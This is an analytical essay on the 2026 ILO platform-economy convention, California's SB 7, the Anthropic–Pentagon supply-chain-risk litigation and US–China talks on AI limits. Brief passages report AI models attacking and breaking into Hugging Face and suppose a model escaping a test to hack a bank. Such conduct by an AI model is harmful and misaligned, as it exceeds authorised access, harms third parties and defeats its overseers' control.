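On 12 June 2026 the conference adopted Convention No. 193, with 406 delegates voting in favour, 8 against and 36 abstaining. The governments of the United States and New Zealand voted against, while Britain and India abstained. Most employers' delegates voted in favour, according to Bot Populi's *Can the new ILO Convention on decent work in the platform economy*, an account by a union official.

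### Notice, explanation and review

Suppose a delivery platform's software suspends a rider because location data suggest that someone else is using her account. Under Article 13 of the ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026), the platform should have told her before she started that automated systems would monitor her and make decisions about her work, and how far those systems affect her working conditions. Workers' representatives have a right to the same information.

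Under Article 15 she can ask for a written explanation of any significant automated decision that harms her working arrangements or access to work. De Stefano, a law professor who advised the workers' side in the talks, argues in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)* (2026) that the explanation should name the factors that mattered, such as ratings, cancellations or signs of fraud. She can also ask for a review of her suspension. The only other decisions that qualify for review are withheld pay, deactivation and dismissal. If the software had merely offered her fewer orders, she could probably have asked for an explanation but not a review.

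Article 15 is less clear about whether a person must carry out the review. It requires review "as appropriate" and, in a separate paragraph, "appropriate human involvement". De Stefano reads this as a right to review by someone who can weigh the facts and reverse the decision. The European Union's closing statement to the negotiators, *ILC114* (2026), also describes the clause as establishing human review. Labour Review's *The ILO Convention on Platform Labour*, by an adviser to an Indian federation of app drivers, counts the clause as a loss because it no longer explicitly requires human review.

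The first reading fits the text better, since a second pass by the same software would hardly be a review. But a platform could argue that having an employee spend ten seconds approving the software's recommendation counts as appropriate involvement, and the convention does not rule this out. The negotiating record will not settle the question either, because, according to De Stefano, the employers' and workers' spokespersons agreed Articles 14, 15 and 17 in private. The EU complained that governments, which have to carry out the treaty, received a finished deal.

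### What the employers won

The American delegate, Lorenzo Riboni, told the conference that "overly rigid rules hinder innovation and harm workers that they intend to help". Platform work changes quickly, and a convention is slow to revise. Some employers also argued that the ILO's mandate covers labour, not technology. MacDonald, Wijekoon and Congiu write in *ILO Adopts a Convention Governing Platform Workers* that the articles on automated management were "very heavily contested" partly for this reason. The mandate objection is weak where software sets someone's pay or ends their job, because those decisions would be labour matters if a manager made them.

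Employers had a better case on the minimum wage. A driver may have two rival apps open while waiting for a fare, and it is not obvious which company, if either, should pay for that time. An hourly minimum also does not suit a genuinely self-employed translator who sets her own prices. It is easier to apply to a driver who cannot set prices or see a fare before accepting it. Such a driver may really be an employee, which is why the two sides fought so hard over how to classify workers.

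The sharpest dispute was over a 2025 proposal by some negotiators to give workers and their representatives access to the source code of platforms' algorithms. According to Bot Populi, American employers were so angry that they urged their government to stay in the ILO just to oppose it. Under the final text, workers get no such right and governments are to protect platforms' commercially sensitive information. Workers probably lost little as a result. A rider needs to know that three late deliveries triggered her suspension, and she can learn that without seeing the code, just as chemical inspectors can check an ink factory without learning the recipe.

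Other changes may cost workers more.

| Subject | Earlier draft | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|
| Automated decisions | Review by a human | Review "as appropriate", with "appropriate human involvement" |
| Fundamental rights | Platforms must not use automated systems to infringe them | Governments must ensure "responsible use" |
| Loss of an account | No "unjustified" grounds | No "unlawful" grounds |
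| Employee or self-employed | Guided "primarily" by the facts | Guided "mainly" by the facts, "among other elements" |
| Minimum wage for the self-employed | Governments extend it where possible and appropriate | Governments consider whether to extend it |
| Governing law | Law of the country where the work happens | "Preferably" that law |

Privacy International's *Joint Civil Society comments on the draft Convention supplemented by a Recommendation* (2026) contains the March 2026 wording on lost accounts and minimum pay, and Labour Review describes the other changes. Replacing "unjustified" with "unlawful" could matter a great deal to the suspended rider, because she would have to find a law that the platform broke, whereas the old wording would have required the platform to have a good reason for cutting her off. De Stefano argues that arbitrary decisions can be unlawful because contract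 law often requires good faith, but that protection will vary from country to country.

The convention also leaves out a presumption of employment, which would have treated platform workers as employees unless the company proved otherwise. Unions still won coverage for the self-employed, and governments must judge a worker's status mainly by the facts, whatever the contract says.

In the World Employment Confederation's *ILO Reaches Compromise on Digital Platform Work* (2026), the confederation's president said the staffing industry could be "reasonably satisfied", although it had wanted a ban on charging fees to job seekers. Staffing agencies compete with platforms, so a ban that also applied to platforms could have helped them. Their position resembles that of the mill owners who wanted inspectors to bring other mills' hours down to match their own.

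The talks took so long that delegates never finished the companion recommendation, a non-binding guide to putting the convention into practice. ILO staff had earlier shortened the convention by moving detail into the recommendation. ITCILO's *Realizing Decent Work in the Platform Economy*, a set of training slides, lists specific bans on processing data about workers' private conversations and union membership among the provisions that moved. Those bans are therefore not in any finished text. Employers gained from the delay, whether or not they intended it. Labour Review expects the ILO to return to the recommendation in two or three years.

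### Adoption is not ratification

Convention No. 193 comes into force twelve months after two countries ratify it. Governments must submit it to their national authorities, but they do not have to ratify it. The EU said only that it would study which measures its members might need. The US government has often declined to ratify ILO conventions and is very unlikely to ratify this one. The ILO cannot fine a country that ratifies the convention but does not comply, although complaints can lead to an investigation.

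The ILO's first convention is a discouraging precedent. In 1919 its members agreed to limit industrial work to eight hours a day and forty-eight a week, down from the sixty hours a week that British mills had accepted in 1850. In more than a century, just over fifty countries have ratified the convention, and Britain and the United States have not. France and Italy ratified it in the 1920s on condition that other countries did too, like a firm that will keep its safeguards only if its rival does. The Montreal Protocol dealt with this problem by restricting trade with countries that stayed out, but ILO conventions contain no trade measures.

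Competition may matter less here than it did in 1919. A French steelworks competed with a British one, but a London taxi app cannot move its drivers to a country with weaker laws. Companies can send online work such as data labelling almost anywhere, though, so one would expect governments to protect drivers and riders first. ITCILO found that national responses do concentrate on transport and delivery, and that the number of laws specific to platform work rose from fewer than 30 in 2024 to more than 80.

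Countries that already have such laws will find it easiest to ratify, so several early ratifications would not prove that the convention had changed much. The convention can also have some effect without ratification because national courts sometimes use ILO standards to interpret their own law, as Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights* points out.

### California's SB 7

Even if fully ratified, the convention would not cover most algorithmic management, because it applies only to platforms. Wolters Kluwer cites an OECD survey of 6,047 managers in six countries, in which 90 per cent of the American managers, and 79 per cent of the European ones on average, worked in firms that used at least one algorithmic management tool. These tools include ordinary software for scheduling shifts and tracking hours.

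California tried to regulate such employers in 2025 with a bill, SB 7. It would have required employers to tell workers when they used automated systems for decisions about jobs. It would also have barred them from disciplining or dismissing anyone on the basis of software alone, and required a person to review cases in which they relied mainly on its output. California's union federation sponsored the bill, and the state's Chamber of Commerce led a broad business coalition against it.

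The legislature passed SB 7, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, two weeks after signing the frontier AI law SB 53. He said the bill put broad restrictions on useful tools and required notices for even the most innocuous ones. He also pointed to the state privacy agency's new rules on automated decisions. His objection to the notices had some merit, since workers who receive one about every scheduling program may stop reading them. That was a reason to cover fewer tools, but a poor one for rejecting human review of dismissals, which are rarer and matter much more.

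SB 53 imposed its main duties on a handful of AI developers, some of which supported it, whereas SB 7 would have affected employers in every industry. Those employers already belonged to a chamber of commerce that could lobby for them, so they did not have to organise from scratch, which Olson's theory suggests a group that large would struggle to do. They also had only one governor to persuade. In Geneva, employers could not block the convention by themselves, so they settled for weaker wording.

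### When a strike is a weak threat

The writers could stop production, a power that most workers affected by AI do not have. An invented example shows how quickly this power shrinks. A company has 1,000 workers who each bring in 100 a day. They want limits on AI that would cost the company 10,000 a day over a three-year contract, or 10.95 million in total. The table shows how long they would have to strike to cost the company more than that, ignoring the wages it saves.

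| | Strikers | Replaced | Loss per day | Days needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well organised, hard to replace | 900 | 0 | 90,000 | 122 |
| Well organised, AI can do half the strikers' work | 900 | 450 | 45,000 | 243 |
| Poorly organised, easy to replace | 200 | 150 | 5,000 | 2,190 |

In the first case, the company has good reason to give way if it believes the strikers can hold out for four months. In the last case, it can ignore them, because the strike would have to continue for six years and few people who earn $5.12 an hour can go without pay for even a few weeks.

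The middle row is a warning for workers who have bargaining power now, because improvements in AI can weaken a strike over AI. A union does better to bargain before employers can manage without its members. The writers did this in 2023, when no studio could have made a watchable series from machine-written scripts. They may have less power when their contract expires in 2030.

Platform workers also face legal obstacles. American labour law protects strikes by employees but not by independent contractors, and self-employed drivers who jointly refuse fares below a certain level may be accused of fixing prices. Article 3 of the convention could help because it requires ratifying countries to promote collective bargaining throughout the platform economy, including for the self-employed.

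Workers who cannot strike effectively depend more on legislators, courts and inspectors. Spain's Riders' Law requires companies to tell workers' representatives the rules behind their algorithms, partly because Spanish courts found that workers could not bargain properly without them. Bot Populi reports that unions have made little use of this right, since neither they nor the labour inspectors have the skills to analyse the systems. The Australian state of New South Wales has extended its safety law to "digital work systems" in all workplaces. Union representatives there can inspect a system if they suspect it breaks the law, even where the workers it manages would be easy to replace.

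## Governments' refusal of limits on AI

Anthropic tried to use a contract to limit what the US military could do with AI, much as Hollywood's writers had used one to limit what studios could do with it. The military would not accept the limits, and in February 2026 the government ordered its agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The same administration has also rejected international rules that some of the largest American AI companies have asked for. These disputes reverse the pattern of most of the earlier ones, in which companies resisted rules that a government wanted.

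### Two limits in a contract

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. By January 2026 the company allowed them many uses it forbade to ordinary customers, including offensive cyber operations. Its terms still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which machines choose and attack targets by themselves. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing these terms.

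In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but still refused to let Claude be used for fighting without supervision or for mass surveillance. It thought Claude was too unreliable to fight unsupervised, though a better model might one day change that. In its complaint, quoted in *Anthropic sues over supply chain risk designation*, it said it had never tested Claude for either use. It also argued that AI makes possible kinds of mass surveillance that legislators had not foreseen, so a use could be lawful and still do great harm.

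The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered in January 2026 that every AI contract include the words "any lawful use". On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers would never hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national security requires. Together, the threats treated Anthropic as both a danger to the military and indispensable to it.

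Amodei refused on 26 February, saying that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

### The penalties

The next day President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving those that depended on it six months to do so. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this ban would have stopped military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to the military. The Treasury, NASA and other agencies began removing Claude within days.

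Hegseth then formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. According to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026), no American company had received such a designation before. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a lawyers' update, reports that the Justice Department later described the penalties more narrowly in court, saying contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Department of War. Anthropic nonetheless says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

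ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the penalties. In a leaked memo, Amodei called the safeguards OpenAI had reportedly negotiated "safety theater". But much of the industry supported Anthropic in court. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs from OpenAI and Google employees acting in a personal capacity and from four technology trade associations. One was CCIA, which had campaigned against state AI laws. CCIA probably cared less about Anthropic's two limits than about what the government might do to the next contractor that refused a demand. Its later criticism of the appeals court, in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), was about uncertainty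 for contractors.

In the two-firm game, a fine of 3 for skipping safeguards led both firms to keep them. The Pentagon's penalties create the opposite incentive. If a government instead fined each firm 3 for keeping its safeguards, the firms would earn 3 each if both kept them, down from 6, and still earn 4 each if both skipped them. They would no longer want a common rule requiring safeguards, because it would leave both worse off. Anthropic did not give way, and the penalties concerned only two clauses, but any company now negotiating with the Pentagon knows it might be penalised for refusing.

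### Who should decide

The government argues that decisions about war belong to people whom voters can remove. After an early ruling in April, the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, said that military authority belonged to the president and the department, "not a tech company" (CGTN, 2026). Congress can change surveillance law or refuse to fund a weapon, but neither it nor the public can vote Amodei out. If every supplier added its own conditions, what a unit could lawfully do in battle might depend on whose software it had bought.

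Contract terms also leave some cases unclear. A ship's defences may have to fire at a swarm of drones faster than any sailor can approve each shot, and a commander would not have time to ask the AI company's lawyers whether that counts as autonomous warfare. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders had told him that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception. He was also alarmed that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's part in a military operation, which press reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Before the penalties, Amodei had told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use.

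Anthropic's lawyer replied that the government can decline to buy the model if it does not meet the government's needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Manufacturers often state what their products are unsafe for, and a ladder company does not take power from its customers by printing a maximum load. The comparison is imperfect because the surveillance limit was about principle as well as performance. But a company can refuse to sell something for a purpose it rejects without deciding what the military does, provided the military can buy from someone else, and Hegseth said he had many other suppliers.

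The argument from democracy therefore justifies ending the contract. It gives no reason to forbid the boot manufacturer to use Claude.

### Two courts, two laws

Anthropic sued in San Francisco and Washington on the same day because the designations rested on different laws, and one designation could be reviewed only by the Washington appeals court.

| | San Francisco district court | Washington appeals court |
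|---|---|---|
| Law | Military procurement law of 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| What counts as a risk | An adversary may sabotage or subvert a military system | Any person may manipulate a product so that it stops working |
| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for its criticism | The government acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Notice | The government had to hear Anthropic first | Hearing Anthropic afterwards was enough |
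| Result | Struck down on 27 August 2026 | Upheld, 2–1, on 25 September 2026 |

Lin's ruling relied heavily on the government's conduct. The government's whole rationale for the designation was a four-page memo in which Michael counted Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the risks. Two days after the date on that memo, he emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. By April the White House was discussing how to work with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model useful for cyber defence. Lin thought officials who really feared sabotage would not have behaved this way. She struck down the designation and blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

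Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority in Washington, accepted that Anthropic had good intentions but thought they were irrelevant under the broader law of 2018, which in his reading "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation, but the company cannot reach a model once it is running on military systems. Katsas answered that Anthropic still shapes each new version in training, and that the military cannot use old versions forever. In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson argued that Congress had been thinking of sabotage and deception, and that a contractor who openly enforces its terms commits neither.

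Katsas's point about new versions is better than Michael's original claim, but it is not specific to Claude. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each version before they use it. When Lin raised such issues, government lawyers replied that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the department cannot check them as it would check hardware. If so, the department has reason to worry about every supplier, including those that accepted its terms. The government conceded to Lin that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other model.

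On 13 October Anthropic asked the full Washington appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that it would grant the rehearing because it has reversed three rulings of this kind since 2018. For now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain, while Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's other business.

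### From Bletchley to Geneva

Governments have mostly discussed international limits on AI at summits, where they sign non-binding statements. Britain held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where the EU and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, declared that frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks and to hold back any model whose risks they could not keep within limits they had set themselves.

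The agreement among governments broke down in Paris in February 2025. About sixty countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain declined. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the meeting that excessive regulation could kill a new industry just as it was taking off. British officials had nearly the opposite complaint, that the text was too vague about how countries would govern AI together and did too little to address national security. A government may therefore refuse to sign because it opposes heavy regulation or because it wants more serious rules.

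The names that hosts gave their summits shifted in emphasis, from the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley to the AI Action Summit in Paris and the AI Impact Summit in India in February 2026. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly voted to create a scientific panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and it chose Geneva for the Dialogue's first session in July 2026. The panel can assess risks but cannot tell governments what to do about them.

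That July, China also launched its own World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), a briefing for a dialogue that month, is about the growing distance between the United States and China.

None of these meetings produced a limit that any government had to obey. Signing required very little of a country, so the number of signatories is poor evidence of how many countries would accept a binding treaty.

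### Companies ask for limits

By September 2026 several leaders of the American AI industry had called for a coordinated slowdown in AI development, warning that AI might begin to improve itself and that people might lose control of it (Xinhua, *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*, 2026). On 22 September Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any attempt to build a "globalist scheme" to control AI. He said AI would be bigger than the industrial revolution and that he would not stifle it, and that the Justice Department would keep watch. Earlier that day the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had asked the leading AI countries to share information about new dangers.

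Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman addressed the UN Security Council the next day. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amodei said, "No leader, no company, and no nation can manage this alone." He wanted governments to begin with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to verify one another's promises, and then create a worldwide alert system. Altman asked for fast, shared reports of incidents and said that OpenAI had slowed its own work before and would do so again.

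Altman's remark weakens the familiar claim that competition leaves AI companies no choice, but there is still reason for a joint rule. A company that pauses alone may lose some customers in a few weeks, and could lose its place in the market if the pause lasts a year. Competitors who agree among themselves to hold back their products may also break antitrust law, so they may need a government to make a long slowdown legal and to enforce it.

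Companies that ask for regulation deserve the same suspicion as DuPont did. Roytburg points out that a few well-funded companies could most easily meet the testing and verification requirements that Amodei and Altman want. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, told the Security Council that the greater danger was a handful of companies and countries controlling AI. When OpenAI's models attacked his company that summer, his staff first tried to defend it with closed American models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests, so they used an open Chinese model. A treaty that made open models impossible to release would have removed that option, along with competitors of OpenAI and Anthropic. The possible benefit to those two companies is a reason to examine the terms closely, but it has no bearing on whether the danger is real.

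### The Washington summit

Trump received the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, at the White House on 24 September. Worry about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). That morning Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" he added, meaning the Justice Department. Xi said the two countries had the ability and responsibility to keep AI "always under human control".

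Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, had already met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York that week and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. China's commerce ministry called this the first dialogue on AI between the two countries, although their officials had discussed it in Geneva in May 2024, under President Joe Biden.

Governments could agree to notify each other of dangerous AI accidents without opening their laboratories or slowing their research. The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar agreement in 1971, when they promised to tell each other at once about any accident that might set off a nuclear war. If an American company's model escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese bank, officials in Beijing might take this for a deliberate attack and retaliate. A call within the hour could prevent that,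 though it would not stop the escape.

The two governments would have to agree on what counts as an incident, and each would have to admit embarrassing failures. The US government can share only what it knows, and Congress has not passed the bill that would require AI companies to report accidents to the federal government.

When the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, their public positions were no closer. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reports that Trump again warned that regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi repeated his call for human control.

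### The case for refusing

There is a strong argument against a joint slowdown, though Trump's speeches do not set it out in much detail. It starts with the risk that one side cheats. Suppose that American laboratories lead Chinese ones by eight months and both governments promise to halve the pace of research. The Americans keep the promise, but the Chinese secretly continue at full speed. The table shows how much of the lead is left when someone discovers the cheating, with progress measured in months of work at the ordinary pace.

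| Months before discovery | American progress | Chinese progress | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| 6 | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| 12 | 6 | 12 | 2 |
| 16 | 8 | 16 | 0 |

America could keep its lead if a rival cheated briefly, so much depends on how quickly the Americans would notice. The sceptics have a good point here, because methods of checking are immature. Satellite images can show a large data centre but not whether its chips are training a new model or running an old one for customers. Inspectors would have to go inside. Chemical companies can hide whatever is irrelevant to an inspection through managed access, but this is harder to arrange for AI, where the model is both the secret and the thing to be checked. The Justice Department told Lin that the Pentagon could not properly evaluate a model from its own supplier, and foreign inspectors would probably find it even harder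 to evaluate a rival's models.

The example also assumes steady progress. If AI speeds up AI research, six months of cheating could yield much more than a three-month lead. Such acceleration is one of the dangers that led industry leaders to call for a slowdown, and it also increases the incentive to break the agreement.

A country benefits from leading in AI because it gets the best cyber defences and weapons first, and its companies earn the money that pays for the next models. International limits also raise concerns about sovereignty, because Americans can vote out a president who regulates AI badly but not a UN agency. The Pentagon made the same argument against Anthropic, its supplier. In both disputes the administration objects to someone else having a say, and to that extent it is motivated more by control than by cost.

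### Replies to the case for refusing

Leading in AI protects a country from its rivals but not from accidents with its own systems. The models that broke into Hugging Face, for example, were American. If the main danger is that a developer loses control of its systems, the country with the most advanced ones may well face it first. A lead reduces that danger only if the leader uses some of it to work more carefully, and in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a team that knows it has a close rival takes less care.

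The Justice Department offers weak protection against the worst cases because prosecutions, like the lawsuits that Dickinson preferred to regulation, come after the harm. The department also has no practical power over laboratories in China. American law alone therefore cannot make Chinese AI safe, which matters if Trump is right that China is a dangerous competitor.

Checks on compliance are still immature, which is a reason to improve them before anyone relies on them. Amodei proposed roughly this order. A government can fund research on verification without promising to slow down. Waiting also has a disadvantage, since the United States can ask for more while it is ahead than it could once China had caught up. American officials faced the same choice in 1946, and their monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted only three more years.

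The case for refusing a general slowdown that nobody could verify is convincing, but the case for refusing smaller steps is weak. The Trump administration seems to know this, because Bessent has proposed one of the measures that the companies requested. Trump rejects every "globalist scheme", but his own government's diplomacy is less absolute.

### What China would accept

China has appeared more cooperative. It signed the Paris statement and does not oppose international oversight of AI within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). But supporting the UN framework commits China to little, because it could veto any penalty that needed a Security Council vote, and the new UN panel and dialogue cannot bind it.

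Xi's phrase about human control also requires little of China. His reported remarks in Washington did not name any kind of research that China would stop or any way for others to check. In November 2024, he and Biden had agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That agreement was useful, but it required neither country to give up anything it was known to want, and it included no inspections. Trump's claim that China shares his position may therefore be partly right. A government can recommend joint rules in general while expecting Washington's refusal to spare it from having to accept any. Some diplomats suspected this of the countries that endorsed the biological weapons protocol in 2001.

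China also wants the United States to loosen its export controls on chips in return. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reports China's complaint that these controls hold back Chinese companies, and Roytburg describes loosening them as one of Xi's main requests that week. Pakistan, a founding member of China's new organisation, told the Security Council that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". Poorer countries have good reason to fear that rich ones will use safety as an excuse to keep AI for themselves. The demand is also convenient for China, which is behind and would gain from any deal in which the leading country slows down and sells it better chips.

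China may still be sincere. It has its own reasons to fear an AI that escapes control, and neither government could rely on the other's promise to slow down. Because the United States has rejected global rules outright, nobody has tested what China would agree to. Washington could do so without giving up much by proposing first that both countries report serious incidents at their own companies, and then that each let the other's experts check how a few large data centres use their chips. If China accepted only the first proposal, that would show it wanted warnings but not inspections. If it demanded chip sales in return for both, the two sides would have to settle who moves first, and the United States could not take back the chips if China later shut the inspectors out.
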